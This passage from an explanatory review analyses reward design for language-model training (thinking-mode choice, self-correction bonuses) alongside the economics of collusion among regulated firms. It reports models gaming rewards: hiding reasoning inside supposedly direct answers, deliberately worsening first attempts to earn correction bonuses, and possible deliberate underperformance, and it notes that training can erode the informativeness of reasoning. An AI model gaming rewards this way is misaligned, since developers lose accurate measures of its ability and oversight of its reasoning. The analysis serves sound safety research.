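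*RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses a clipped difference as the reward in a method designed for questions whose answers a program cannot easily check. After the model reasons about a question, the training program measures the average probability that the model gives to the words of the known correct answer. The program then subtracts the average probability that the model gives to those words without any reasoning, and sets negative results to zero. When Yu and colleagues rewarded the raw probability instead, a model with 7 billion weights scored 52.7% rather than 55.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems, and 54.1% rather than 56.5% on a set of science and mathematics problems.

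RLPR attributes the benefit of subtracting the unaided score to removing a bias that comes from the question and answer themselves. But that score is the same for every piece of reasoning about a question, so subtracting it would make no difference on average. Unless the improvement is chance, it must come from the clipping, which gives zero reward to all reasoning that does worse than no reasoning. Clipping also makes rewards vary less on questions the model can already answer unaided, and RLPR discards questions whose rewards vary little, so the reference works partly as a filter on the training data.

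The cancellation fails more dangerously when the reference is part of what the model samples. In the system of Mehrab and colleagues, where first answers collapsed, each output contained its own first answer, so the reference varied within the group and subtracting the group mean could not remove it. An output that goes from 0.2 to 0.6 improves by 0.4 and earns a higher reward than one that goes from 0.5 to 0.7, even though its final score is lower.

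Clipping can also cause trouble when it is applied to probability ratios. Many training systems generate answers with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same text. The system corrects for this by multiplying each answer's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, which designers usually cap so that a few huge values don't swamp the rest. Han and Hu show that capping makes the average score nonzero, so adding a constant to every reward changes the expected step. Subtracting the group mean removes the constant, because the constant raises the mean by the same amount. RLP also caps such ratios, but only after subtracting the group mean, so the unaided prediction still cancels.

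### Choosing when to think

In RLP the model always thinks. Suppose it could skip the thought and receive a reward of zero. A group might then contain two thoughts with rewards $S_1 - B$ and $S_2 - B$ and two skips with rewards of 0, so $B$ would no longer cancel. If the lagged copy were badly out of date, $B$ would be too low, every thought would look worthwhile, and the model would learn to think too often. That would be a reason to choose the lag carefully in this version, but it doesn't apply to RLP itself.

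The choice of mode is part of the model's sampled behaviour, so anything that treats the two modes differently depends on that behaviour, and the proof no longer covers it. Consider a group with two answers after thinking, both correct, and two direct answers, one correct and one wrong. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.75. The advantages sum to +0.5 for the thinking answers and −0.5 for the direct ones, so the model moves towards thinking. If the designer adds a bonus of 0.5 to both direct answers, the advantages sum to zero for each mode and the push towards thinking disappears, although the difference between the two direct answers stays the same.

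Several methods derive such terms from the model's own performance. *HiPO* (2025) adjusts the treatment of direct answers by a fixed fraction of the thinking answers' average reward, to keep the model from always choosing the more accurate thinking mode. *Think Only When You Need with Large Hybrid-Reasoning Models* (2025) samples a group of answers in each mode and derives a yes-or-no reward from the two averages. Under such a rule, one mode can win because the other has got worse. *Thinkless* (2025) has the model begin each answer with a marker for short or long, and trains that marker separately from the rest of the answer so that the model doesn't end up using only one mode.

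*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) documents how models game the choice between thinking and answering directly. Designers often reward a correct direct answer more than a correct answer after thinking, because direct answers take less compute to produce. The training program counts a response as direct if it opens with an empty thinking block. Under an earlier method, AutoThink, the model learned to close the empty block and then think anyway, writing "Wait" and "Alternatively" in what was supposed to be the plain solution. After the first stage of that training, its direct answers to problems from the 2024 AIME averaged 10,845 tokens, nearly as many as the 11,976 in its thinking answers.

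Their remedy is a limit on length that comes from the model itself. An answer in thinking mode ends with a clean write-up of the solution, and a direct answer should be about as long as that write-up. For each problem, the program averages the length of the write-ups in the group's thinking answers and doubles it. A direct answer over this limit earns −2, right or wrong. Within the limit, a correct direct answer earns 2 and a wrong one −1, while thinking answers earn 1 or 0. If $q$ is the model's chance of being right without thinking and $t$ its chance with thinking, answering directly pays when

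$$2q - (1 - q) > t, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{1 + t}{3}.$$

On a problem where thinking always works, the model should skip thinking only if it would be right more than two thirds of the time without it. If thinking works 70% of the time, that threshold falls to 57%. The success rate with thinking therefore sets the threshold for skipping it, but the model can't increase its reward by getting worse at thinking, because both modes are rewarded for correct answers and not for the difference between their success rates.

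The limit is a threshold, so it does affect what the model learns. The model could loosen it by writing longer solutions after thinking, but a thinking answer earns nothing extra for a long write-up. The longer write-up raises the limit for the direct answers in its group, and if more of them then earn a reward of 2, the group mean rises and the thinking answer's own advantage falls. Sampling alone therefore creates no incentive to inflate the limit, though both kinds of answer could still grow longer together because they share weights.

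Gan and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for 600 steps, and its direct answers on the AIME problems averaged 995 tokens. Those from AdaptThink, a rival method that sets the same limit for every problem, averaged 4,076 tokens at its default setting. Across five sets of mathematics problems, training by Gan and colleagues raised accuracy from 37.0% to 41.0% and shortened the average answer from 12,736 tokens to 5,893. When the researchers removed the length rule from the reward, the disguised thinking came back.

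On the hardest problems, the trained model saved little length by skipping thinking. It answered only 1.7% of the 2024 AIME problems directly, yet its average answer there was half as long as before, so it had mainly learned to think more briefly. It skipped thinking more often on the AMC, an easier competition, where it gave 29% of its answers directly.

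## Collusion between separately owned firms

A leave-one-out cap gives no firm a reason to raise its cost alone, but firms can still gain by raising their costs together. Members of an ordinary cartel agree on a price or divide up the customers. Regulated monopolies already have separate customers and a regulator who sets their prices, so they collude by not cutting costs or by jointly misreporting how efficient they could be.

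Economists model collusion between separately owned firms in two ways. In the first, the firms sign a secret side contract that fixes what each will do and who pays whom, and economists assume that someone enforces it. In the second, called tacit collusion, there is no contract, and a firm keeps its cost high only because it expects the other to stop cooperating later if it doesn't. *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives* (Chong and Huet, 2006) gives reasons to concentrate on tacit collusion: courts are unlikely to enforce an illegal contract, regulated firms operate far apart, and the authorities can offer leniency to a firm that informs on the others. Theorists still use side contracts because they show the most that colluding firms could achieve.

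### The two-firm example in repeated play

In Potters and colleagues' example, if both firms choose the same cost $c$, the price equals $c$ under either rule. Profit is then zero, so each firm gets only its benefit of slack, $40c - c^2$. This benefit is highest at a cost of 20, where each firm gets 400 and customers pay five times the efficient price.

Suppose one firm keeps its cost at 20 and the other defects. Under the leave-one-out cap, the defector's price stays at 20 whatever it does. Its best cost is $3 + 20/4 = 8$, and its payoff is

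$$(20 - 8) \times 24 + 40 \times 8 - 8^2 = 544.$$

The other firm now has a cost of 20 and a price of 8, and its payoff falls to 40. Under the inclusive cap, a defector that cuts its cost also lowers its own price. Its best choice is a cost of 13.1, which gives it a price of 16.6.

| Payoff per round | Leave-one-out cap | Inclusive cap |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms compete | 144 | 353 |
| Both collude at a cost of 20 | 400 | 400 |
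| A firm defects while the other colludes | 544 | 441 |
| A firm colludes while the other defects | 40 | 312 |

In a single round a firm does better by defecting, so collusion has to rest on what happens later. The standard test assumes a harsh strategy, the grim trigger: collude until the other firm defects, then compete forever. Let $V_C$, $V_D$ and $V_N$ be the payoffs from colluding, defecting and competing, and let $r$ be the discount rate, so that a payoff in the next round is worth $1/(1+r)$ of the same payoff now. A firm keeps colluding if

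$$V_C + \frac{V_C}{r} \ge V_D + \frac{V_N}{r}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad r \le \frac{V_C - V_N}{V_D - V_C}.$$

The numerator is what a defector loses in each later round, and the denominator is its immediate gain. The threshold is $256/144 = 1.78$ under the leave-one-out cap and $47.0/41.1 = 1.14$ under the inclusive cap. The leave-one-out rule greatly increases both the immediate gain from defecting and the later losses. Potters and colleagues report that the increase in losses always outweighs the increase in gain when demand and the marginal benefit of slack are linear, as they are here.

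Both thresholds are very high. At a discount rate of 1.78, a firm values a payoff in the next round at only 36% of the same payoff now. If price reviews came every five years and firms discounted the future at 10% a year, $r$ would be about 0.61, low enough for collusion under either rule. Competing in every round is also an equilibrium under both rules, as are many outcomes in between. The thresholds therefore show only that collusion is possible over a wider range of discount rates under the leave-one-out cap. Potters and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment to find out how people would behave under each rule.

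### What the players did

Students at Tilburg University played the roles of the two firms for money. The software paired them for 50 rounds, with 16 pairs under the leave-one-out rule and 13 under the inclusive rule. In each round both players chose a cost between 0 and 25, saw the resulting price caps, set their prices and learned their payoffs. An on-screen calculator showed the payoffs for any combination of costs.

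Average costs started at about 13 under both rules and then rose. By round 40 the average was 18.4 under the leave-one-out rule, while under the inclusive rule it never exceeded 16.8. Pairs under the leave-one-out rule colluded fully, with both costs at 20, in an average of 27.3 of the 50 rounds, compared with 11.3 under the inclusive rule. Almost 40% of the leave-one-out pairs did so in more than 40 rounds, while over 60% of the inclusive pairs never colluded fully.

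Potters and colleagues also measured welfare, the combined benefit to customers and firms, as a share of the best possible.

| | One-shot competition | Full collusion | Average in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out cap | 100% | 73% | 76% |
| Inclusive cap | 91% | 73% | 88% |

The two rules ranked in the opposite order from the one-shot prediction. The inclusive rule came close to its modest prediction, while the leave-one-out rule did little better than full collusion. The size of the loss depends on how much of the area under the demand curve is counted. The printed percentages match a calculation that ignores any benefit customers would still get at prices above 25, the highest cost a player could choose. Counting the whole area raises the figure for full collusion from 73% to 84% but does not change the ranking.

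The rule that is best without collusion did worse here because it leaves competing firms with little. That makes it attractive to a regulator, but it also gives the firms a lot to gain by colluding. Under the inclusive rule, competing firms already get 353 of the 400 points they could have, and the 47 points they could gain by colluding are a weak reason to trust a separately owned firm.

The players adjusted to each other step by step rather than following a grim trigger. Under the leave-one-out rule, players whose cost had been below their partner's raised it by 2.7 on average in the next round, and those whose cost had been above lowered it by 2.1. Under the inclusive rule, the adjustments were about half as large. Players knew when the game would end, and costs dropped in the last rounds, when there was little future cooperation left to lose. In strict theory, players would not collude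 in a game with a known end, because nobody has a reason to cooperate in round 50, so nobody has one in round 49, and so on back to the start.

Potters and colleagues suggest that the leave-one-out rule makes signals clearer. When a player's own cost has no effect on its own price, a high cost helps only the other player. In their example, a player who moves from the competitive cost of 4 to 5 loses 1 point and gives the partner 31.5. No cost above 9.25 is a selfish best response to any choice the partner makes, so a cost of 13 is clearly an invitation to collude. Under the inclusive rule, a purely selfish player would choose almost exactly 13, so the partner can't tell whether that cost is an invitation. This explanation fits the stronger reactions, but the experiment did not test it separately from the difference in what players stood to gain.

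### Conversation, group size and unequal firms

A later experiment shows that the reversal does not always occur. *Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) let players talk in an anonymous chat before every round. In the main comparison, 423 students played in groups of two or three firms for at least 20 rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Customers bought a fixed amount whatever the price. The most profitable joint cost was 12, and the competitive cost under the leave-one-out rule was 1, the lowest that players could choose.

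Groups colluded fully in 52.8% of rounds under each rule. The average price was 9.71 under the leave-one-out rule and 10.32 under the inclusive rule, which is significant only at the 10% level. This difference came from the rounds without full collusion, where prices averaged 7.29 under the leave-one-out rule and 8.61 under the inclusive rule. The better incentives of the leave-one-out rule therefore still lowered prices when groups failed to agree, though prices stayed far above the competitive level.

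With two equal firms, the case Potters and colleagues had studied, the results were again in the same direction as theirs. Full collusion was more frequent under the leave-one-out rule (73.8% of rounds against 56.2%) and prices were slightly higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. Differences between the two experiments could explain the weaker effect, since players who can chat have less need for clear signals, and the threshold discount rate for equal firms is 1 under both rules when demand is fixed. A regulator should therefore not choose an inclusive average in the hope of preventing collusion. It is safer to conclude that a leave-one-out reference offers no protection against it.

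Dijkstra and colleagues also tried a best-practice yardstick, which gives every firm a price equal to the lowest cost in the industry. Groups colluded fully in 92% of rounds under this yardstick, although it sounds the strictest. If all firms have a cost of 12 and one cuts its cost to 11, its price falls to 11 as well. The firm gains no profit and gives up some slack, so no firm has a reason to defect.

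Under an inclusive yardstick, adding firms can make collusion easier, although economists usually expect the opposite. Each firm's own cost has less weight in the average, so competition is tougher and firms gain more by agreeing to avoid it. In the two-firm example, the threshold discount rate is 1.14. With five firms it is 1.44, and as the group grows it approaches the leave-one-out value of 1.78. *Industry structure and collusion with uniform yardstick competition* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2017) likewise finds that adding equal firms may help collusion in theory, and that the effect was stronger in the laboratory than the theory implies. In the 2015 results, three equal firms colluded fully in 71.7% of rounds under the inclusive rule, compared with 56.2% for two. Under the leave-one-out rule, three firms colluded fully less often than two (62.8% compared with 73.8%). These groups are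 very small, so the results are weak evidence of how a thousand hospitals would behave.

Differences in firm size hinder collusion more consistently. Under the inclusive rule, 64.2% of rounds ended in full collusion when firms were equal in size, compared with 45.1% when they were unequal. Under the leave-one-out rule, the figures were 68.3% and 42.7%.

In one of the unequal industries, one firm is twice as large as the other, and the price is the average of their costs weighted by size. When they compete, the large firm chooses a cost of 8, because its own cost makes up two thirds of its price, and the small firm chooses 4. The price is then 6.67. On each unit it sells, the small firm makes 2.67 in profit and has a benefit of slack worth 3.33, for a total of 6, which is the same as it would get by colluding at a cost of 12. The large firm gets 4 per unit from competing and 6 from colluding.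 Because the small firm already benefits from the large firm's high cost, it gains nothing from an agreement, and by the grim-trigger test collusion should never last. The players still colluded fully in 43.4% of rounds, so the test is too strict to predict what people do when they can talk.

### Side payments and private information

The large firm could solve the problem by paying the small one to cooperate. *Collusion-proof yardstick competition* (Tangerås, 2002) studies such payments when the regulator takes collusion into account in designing the scheme. In the model, the firms agree on a side contract before either learns how productive it is, and they cannot communicate afterwards. Tangerås finds that collusion reduces social welfare only if the firms can commit to side payments. A plausible reason is that a well-designed scheme can make any joint lie bad for at least one firm, which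 will then take part only if the other compensates it. The equal firms in the experiments needed no payments because the price rule did not account for collusion, and a joint rise in costs helped both.

When firms can make side payments, the regulator has to give up some efficiency to keep them honest. Compared with the best scheme for firms that don't collude, the collusion-proof scheme distorts efficiency more for low-productivity firms and less for high-productivity ones. This follows the usual logic of regulation under private information, in which a productive firm gains less from posing as an unproductive one if the contract for unproductive firms is unattractive.

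In these models, each firm has information that the regulator lacks and that is correlated with the other firm's. Armstrong and Sappington's scheme of bonuses and penalties uses this correlation to deter a firm from lying alone, but if two low-cost firms both report high costs, each collects the bonus.

*Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation* (Laffont and Martimort, 1998) examines how much a regulator can still achieve when firms collude. It models two people who each place either a high or a low value on a public project, such as a bridge. A planner asks for their values, then decides how much to build and how much each must pay. Both would like to understate their value to pay less, much as a firm would like to overstate its cost. Laffont and Martimort expect their results to carry over to regulated firms. A third party, who stands in for long acquaintance between the two people,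 offers them a side contract that tells them what to report and sets payments between them. When they receive this offer, each knows their own value but cannot prove it to the other.

When the two people don't collude, a slight correlation is again enough for the ideal outcome, and neither gains from their private knowledge. When they do, the outcome depends on how strong the correlation is.

- If the values are unrelated, collusion costs the planner nothing. Neither person knows more about the other than the planner does, so acting together gives them no advantage, although their private knowledge still costs the planner something, as it would without collusion.
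- If the correlation is weak, the planner builds the ideal amount only when both report a high value, and too little otherwise. People with a high value keep some gain.
- If the correlation is almost perfect, the planner can get close to the ideal again.

The last result depends on the threat of a large charge. If two people both report a high value, the planner treats them as well as if they had both reported a low one, so they gain nothing by lying together. To recover the cost of this, the planner imposes the charge when only one person reports a high value. That person pays it, and nothing is built. Disagreement is rare, so the planner rarely gives up a useful project. Two people whose values differ would like to avoid the charge by both reporting a low value, but they cannot verify each other's values, and a side contract to do this would also tempt people with a high value to deceive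 their partners.

The planner's advantage came from the colluders not knowing each other's values, so the threat no longer works if they can verify them. With almost perfect correlation, the planner's best option is then to build the same reduced amount whether one or both report a low value, so most of what the second report could have added is lost.

Tangerås reaches the opposite conclusion, that the benefit of yardstick competition vanishes as correlation becomes nearly perfect. *Collusion-Proof Yardstick Competition* (Tangerås, 1999), an earlier version of the paper, explicitly contrasts this with Laffont and Martimort's result. The timing of the side contract probably explains much of the disagreement. In Tangerås's model, the firms make their agreement before either has private information, so they have nothing to hide from each other when they settle its terms. Greater similarity makes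 firms better yardsticks for each other when they act separately, but it makes comparing them less useful when they collude. If they almost always turn out alike and have agreed on a common report, the second report gives the regulator almost no new information.

### Evidence from regulated industries

Evidence from outside the laboratory is much harder to interpret. Regulators have applied yardsticks to British water companies, Dutch and Spanish energy grids, Japanese railways and Norwegian buses. According to Dijkstra and colleagues, some of these schemes improved efficiency or lowered prices, while others were less successful. Costs can stay high because firms collude, but also because the regulator compared unlike firms or the price rule gave weak incentives, so a disappointing result is not in itself a sign of collusion.

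A firm can also distort a benchmark on its own. A network operator might book a repair as an investment if the benchmark counts only running costs, or delay maintenance until after the year that the regulator will use for comparison. Research on strategic behaviour under benchmarking, such as Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2004) and Agrell and Teusch (2020), therefore covers more than collusion. To show collusion, an investigator needs evidence that the firms' choices depended on one another, for example that one firm let its costs rise after another had done so, and that no common cause explains both increases. Cost accounts rarely provide enough evidence, because higher wages or fuel prices also raise all firms' costs together.

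Few economists had looked for such evidence when the main studies appeared. In 2006, Chong and Huet knew of only two earlier studies of collusion under yardstick competition, both theoretical. In 2015, Dijkstra and colleagues still thought that little research had examined how much collusion offsets the benefits of yardsticks. The laboratory results show that people in the role of regulated firms often collude when the rules make it worthwhile, but they don't measure how often managers do so when auditors, shareholders and competition authorities are watching.

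### What firms need in order to collude

Collusion requires a shared gain, a way to coordinate and a way to deter defection. A model by Chong and Huet shows how much each matters under different rules. In the model, two firms always have the same productivity, which they know and the regulator does not. When productivity is high, each firm can claim that it is low and put in less effort. Suppose this saves each firm 10. If their reports disagree, the regulator knows that the firm claiming low productivity has lied, because no firm gains by pretending to be more productive than it is.

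Suppose the regulator fines the liar. A firm that expects the other to be honest will then be honest too, but a firm that expects the other to lie saves 10 by lying as well and gets nothing by telling the truth. Mutual honesty and mutual lying are therefore both equilibria, even in a single round. Both firms gain if they both lie, so they need only coordinate on lying and don't have to deter defection, since neither wants to defect.

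If the regulator instead pays a reward $A$ to a firm that tells the truth when the other lies, any reward above 10 makes honesty the better choice in a single round, whatever the other firm does. Collusion now needs deterrence as well. If productivity is high in every round and the firms use a grim trigger, a firm that informs on its partner collects $A$ once and gives up 10 in every later round, so collusion lasts as long as

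$$r \le \frac{10}{A - 10}.$$

A reward of 15 breaks up collusion only between firms with a discount rate above 200%. For firms with a rate of 10%, the reward has to exceed 110, eleven times what each firm gains from a lie. Chong and Huet doubt that a regulator could promise very high rewards. In their one-shot analysis the reward also has an upper limit, because firms with low productivity would otherwise pretend to have high productivity to collect it.

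They consider auctions as another way to break up collusion. The regulator periodically sells the right to serve each region and applies the yardstick between auctions. A firm that hopes to win both regions has a reason to bid against its partner, which undermines their cooperation if the rights last long enough and the firms are moderately patient. Very impatient firms may find it easier to divide the regions between themselves at the auction, in which case it can help them collude.

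A regulator can also reduce the firms' shared gain from collusion, as in the industry with one large and one small firm, or hinder coordination by making it harder for one firm to interpret the other's high cost as an invitation to collude. Deterring defection matters only where each firm keeps its own profit and could therefore gain by betraying the other.

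## How modes that share weights can move together

Suppose one owner buys both firms in the two-firm example. Each plant's price is still the other plant's cost, so the reference is still leave-one-out. But the owner cares about the sum of the two payoffs, which works out to

$$V_1 + V_2 = 40c_1 - c_1^2 + 40c_2 - c_2^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(c_1 - c_2)^2.$$

The sum is highest, at 800, when both costs are 20. A separately owned firm whose rival stays at 20 does best by cutting its own cost to 8, but the same cut at one plant would bring an owner of both only 544 + 40 = 584. To keep both costs high, separate firms need a shared gain, a way to coordinate and a way to deter defection, while a single owner needs only the shared gain and will keep them high even if the game lasts one round.

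Two modes of one model resemble the two plants. The same weights produce both, and neither mode has a separate reward that it could increase by defecting. If the reward rises when the reference mode gets worse, there is therefore no competing incentive to disrupt the collusion.

The obvious objection is that modes have no interests. An owner knows the price rule and wants money, while a non-thinking mode wants nothing. But the owner's motive matters to the argument only because it turns a higher joint payoff into worse performance, and in training that can happen in four ways:

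- **Direct gradient.** The training step acts on the reference mode itself and makes it worse, because that raises the reward.
- **Spillover.** The step is meant to improve only the performance, but it also changes the reference, because both depend on the same weights.
- **Selection.** A developer compares several training runs, settings or checkpoints and keeps the one with the largest gap.
- **Deliberate coordination.** A capable model works out how the score depends on its reference mode and underperforms there.

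Only deliberate coordination requires anything like an interest.

### One training step, two modes

Let $A$ and $B$ be the levels of the performance mode and the reference mode, and let $a$ and $b$ be their gradients, the directions of weight change that raise each level fastest. A small weight change $\Delta\theta$ then changes $A$ by about $a \cdot \Delta\theta$ and $B$ by about $b \cdot \Delta\theta$, where the dot is the inner product (the sum of the products of matching components).

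If training follows the gradient of $A - B$ with step size $\eta$, then $\Delta\theta = \eta(a - b)$ and

$$\Delta A = \eta\,(|a|^2 - a \cdot b), \qquad \Delta B = \eta\,(a \cdot b - |b|^2).$$

The term $-\eta|b|^2$ is the direct gradient, a push against the reference mode. A stop-gradient on $B$ removes it. The step becomes $\Delta\theta = \eta a$, and

$$\Delta A = \eta\,|a|^2, \qquad \Delta B = \eta\; a \cdot b.$$

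What remains in $\Delta B$ is spillover. It is positive if the changes that help one mode also help the other, and negative if they hurt it. Take $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a step size of 0.1:

| Training rule | Change in $A$ | Change in $B$ | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of $A - B$ | +0.04 | −0.04 | +0.08 |
| Stop-gradient on $B$ | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.04 |

The model with the larger gap is worse in both modes. The gap can also grow while both modes decline. With $b = (1.2, 0.5)$, for example, following the gradient of $A - B$ lowers $A$ by 0.02 and $B$ by about 0.05. This happens whenever $a \cdot b$ exceeds $|a|^2$, meaning that training to improve the performance mode alone would improve the reference mode even more.

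A stop-gradient prevents that targeted damage, but the reference can still change. With $b = (-0.6, 0.8)$, the step raises $A$ by 0.10 and lowers $B$ by 0.06. The drop in $B$ is a side effect that nothing in the rule would correct.

Selecting among training runs can widen the gap between the performance and reference modes without any gradient. Suppose a developer trains a model ten times, and chance alone makes each mode's accuracy vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, independently of the other mode. If the developer picks the run where the performance mode's accuracy exceeds the reference mode's by the most, that gap will on average be about 4.4 points above the mean. Half of the increase comes from a better performance mode and half from a worse reference mode. This happens even if all ten runs use a stop-gradient.

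### Paying a model to correct itself

Rewards for self-correction are the hard case because the reference is an answer the model has just written. The model answers a question, receives an instruction to look for errors, and answers again. The developer wants the second answer to be better than the first.

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) worked with two Gemini models. They first trained only the second attempt, expecting the difference between the two attempts to grow. Both attempts improved, but the difference did not grow, because the model learned to give a better first answer and then mostly repeat it. This is spillover with $a \cdot b$ about as large as $|a|^2$.

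A designer who wants real corrections is therefore tempted to pay for the gap. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, and let the total return be

$$r_1 + r_2 + k(r_2 - r_1) = (1 - k)\,r_1 + (1 + k)\,r_2.$$

| First attempt, second attempt | $k = 0$ | $k = 0.5$ | $k = 1$ | $k = 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Wrong, right | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 11 |
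| Right, wrong | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | −9 |
| Wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Once $k$ exceeds 1, a wrong attempt followed by a right one earns more reward than two right ones, but a model that fails first may fail again. If it always keeps a correct answer and repairs a wrong one with probability $q$, failing first has the higher expected reward when $q(1 + k) > 2$. At $k = 10$, that means any $q$ above about 18%. Genuine mistakes are hard to repair. Kumar and colleagues' final mathematics model fixed only 14.5% of its own, but a mistake that a model could have avoided is much easier to fix.

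The SCoRe method uses $k = 10$, yet the first attempts did not collapse. On 500 mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60.0% on the first attempt and from 41.4% to 64.4% on the second. On a set of programming problems, first-attempt accuracy fell from 53.7% to 52.4%, while second-attempt accuracy rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

The protection comes from how SCoRe assigns credit. According to an appendix, each attempt is credited only with its immediate reward, so the first attempt gets credit for $r_1$ and only the second gets credit for the bonus. Training therefore never reinforces a wrong first attempt for leading to a good correction. In reinforcement learning, withholding credit this way serves the same purpose as a stop-gradient.

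SCoRe also restrains the first attempt directly, but mostly before it introduces the bonus. In an initial stage, Kumar and colleagues reward only the second attempt and heavily penalize first attempts that drift from those of the original model, which is meant to keep the two attempts from becoming the same. The next stage adds the bonus and lowers the penalty weight from 0.1 or 0.25 to 0.01. The strong restraint is therefore gone by the time the model could gain reward by failing its first attempt.

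This way of assigning credit has a side effect that Kumar and colleagues don't mention. The first attempt is already fixed when the model writes the second, so $r_1$ is only a baseline for the second attempt and drops out of the expected step. After a right first attempt, a right second one earns 1 and a wrong one −10. After a wrong first attempt, a right second one earns 11 and a wrong one 0. The difference is 11 in both cases, so on average the bonus for progress has the same effect as multiplying the second attempt's correctness reward by 11. Removing the bonus lowered second-attempt accuracy from 64.4% to 62.6%, a difference of nine problems out of 500, which could be chance.

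Passing later reward back to the first attempt would restore the danger. The same appendix reports one such test, in which the first attempt got 80% of the credit for what followed and $k$ was 1. The first attempt's return was then

$$r_1 + 0.8\,(2r_2 - r_1) = 0.2\,r_1 + 1.6\,r_2,$$

so a correct first answer still paid, and the model went back to repeating itself. At $k = 10$ the same calculation gives $-7r_1 + 8.8r_2$. The published test stayed on the safe side of the line.

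### What happened when the first attempt shared the bonus

The model in *MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes a picture of a chart and writes a program to redraw it. It then receives the redrawn chart, or the error message if the program crashed, and writes a second version. A score from 0 to 100 measures how well the redrawn chart matches the original's type, layout, text and colours.

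In one experiment, both versions shared a reward equal to the second version's score, plus a bonus of 0.1 (a perfect score is 1) whenever the second version beat the first.

| | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| First version, score | 81.8 | 66.7 |
| First versions that ran | 91.8% | 64.5% |
| Second version, score | 83.9 | 84.3 |
| Charts improved by the second version | 3.4% | 87.5% |

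The model had become excellent at self-correction as measured by the share of charts it improved, but the final charts users would receive were hardly any better.

The direct gradient is enough to explain the poor first versions, which Tang and colleagues describe as intentional. It was also enough to explain the collapsed first answers in Mehrab and colleagues' system. Deliberate coordination would produce different evidence. A model that understood the scoring could write a poor first version the first time it encountered the bonus, before any training step had rewarded doing so, and it might stop if a prompt told it that first versions counted.

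Tang and colleagues then gave the first version's score half the weight of the second's. First versions recovered to 85.0 and second ones reached 85.5, but the model now repeated its program in 55.6% of cases. Sabotaging the first version could still increase the total reward under this rule, because lowering its score by 0.05 reduces the reward by only 0.025 and can earn a bonus of 0.1. The model didn't learn to do this in training. An incentive has an effect only if the model samples the behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it.

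A rule for small models shows how the danger can also depend on ability. Cho, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models*, report that rewarding only $r_2 - r_1$ often led to deliberately worse first attempts, while rewarding only $r_2$ tied the two attempts together. Their compromise is

$$0.5\,r_1 + (r_2 - r_1) = r_2 - 0.5\,r_1,$$

and the words of both attempts share the credit. They present the rule as a way to keep the first attempt from collapsing, although $r_1$ still has a minus sign. Even so, one model's first-attempt accuracy on a set of programming problems rose from 9.0% to 45.0%. (Some of that was recovery, because an earlier version of the model had managed 43.8% with worked examples in its prompt.)

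Cho and colleagues' figures suggest why. After training, the model kept 96% of its correct answers and repaired 20% of its wrong ones. If we count each program as either right or wrong, a right first attempt earns 0.96 − 0.5 = 0.46 on average and a wrong one earns 0.20. The model earns more when its first attempt is right, but only because it is bad at repairs. If it could repair more than 46% of its errors, the same rule would favour getting the first attempt wrong. Results from these models, which have about a billion weights, are therefore poor evidence that the rule is safe for strong ones.

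They also tried SCoRe's restraint on first attempts, but training collapsed. When this small model's second attempt was wrong, it was nearly identical to the first in 93% of cases, so holding the first attempt in place also held the second in place. Training did not collapse when they first taught the model to give different second answers.

Some other designs from the last two years reward correcting an error, while others reward early success. *M3-AD* (2026), which trains a model to spot defects in industrial products, has a separate reward for reflection. This reward is positive only when the model turns a wrong judgment into a right one, and slightly negative when it reflects on a judgment that was already right. Taken alone, it favours an initial error, so designers are still proposing the risky form. *MusaCoder* (2026), a system for writing programs that run on graphics chips, uses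 a weighted average of the first attempt's score and the best score over all attempts, plus a bonus for early success. *A Simple "Try Again" Can Elicit Multi-Turn LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives a correct answer a smaller reward the later it comes.

The table compares the rewards under several of these rules, scoring a right attempt as 1 and a wrong one as 0. The *MusaCoder* row assumes equal weights and leaves out the early bonus.

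| Rule | Right, then right | Wrong, then right |
|---|---|---|
| Difference only | 0 | 1 |
| Cho and colleagues | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tang and colleagues, bonus only | 1 | 1.1 |
| Tang and colleagues, bonus and half weight on the first version | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| *MusaCoder* | 1 | 0.5 |

The other defence is to credit each role separately. *PAG* (2025) has one model answer a question, judge its own answer, and revise only if it judged the answer wrong. If both roles shared one return, the model could raise it by giving obviously wrong answers that are easy to judge. *PAG* trains each turn independently, which kept the judging role from collapsing.

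Checkpoint selection can bring the problem back after training. Kumar and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest training reward, and Cho and colleagues did the same instead of using their validation set. Under the rule $r_2 - 0.5r_1$, a checkpoint that goes from 30% to 50% scores 0.35, while one that goes from 45% to 54% scores only 0.315, although it is better on both attempts. Ranking methods by their gap carries the same risk. With one of the small models, a rival method that trained only the second attempt gained 19.0 points, from 36.4% to 55.4%. Cho and colleagues' own method gained only 12.2 points, from 48.2% to 60.4%, but scored higher on both attempts.

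### Spillover from later text to earlier text

Withholding credit from one mode does not prevent spillover from training another, as Tang and colleagues found. In one stage of their training, the model wrote one program for each chart and then eight revisions of it. Only the revisions contributed to the gradient, but the first programs also improved, from a score of 75.2 before this stage to 79.8 after it. Kumar and colleagues had seen the same effect when they trained only second attempts.

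In both cases the spillover was welcome, because better revisions and better first drafts call on the same skill. Elsewhere it could be harmful. Developers often want to train a model's final answers without changing the reasoning before them, so that the reasoning remains an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. A common precaution is to penalize only the final answer. But the same weights produce the reasoning, so training that makes a model less likely to mention something in its answers may also make it less likely to mention it in its reasoning. The experiments with first and second attempts make this plausible, since training on later text changed earlier text even though no credit passed between them. However, those experiments concern code and mathematics, and they don't show how often reasoning loses information in this way.

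### The thinking leakage study

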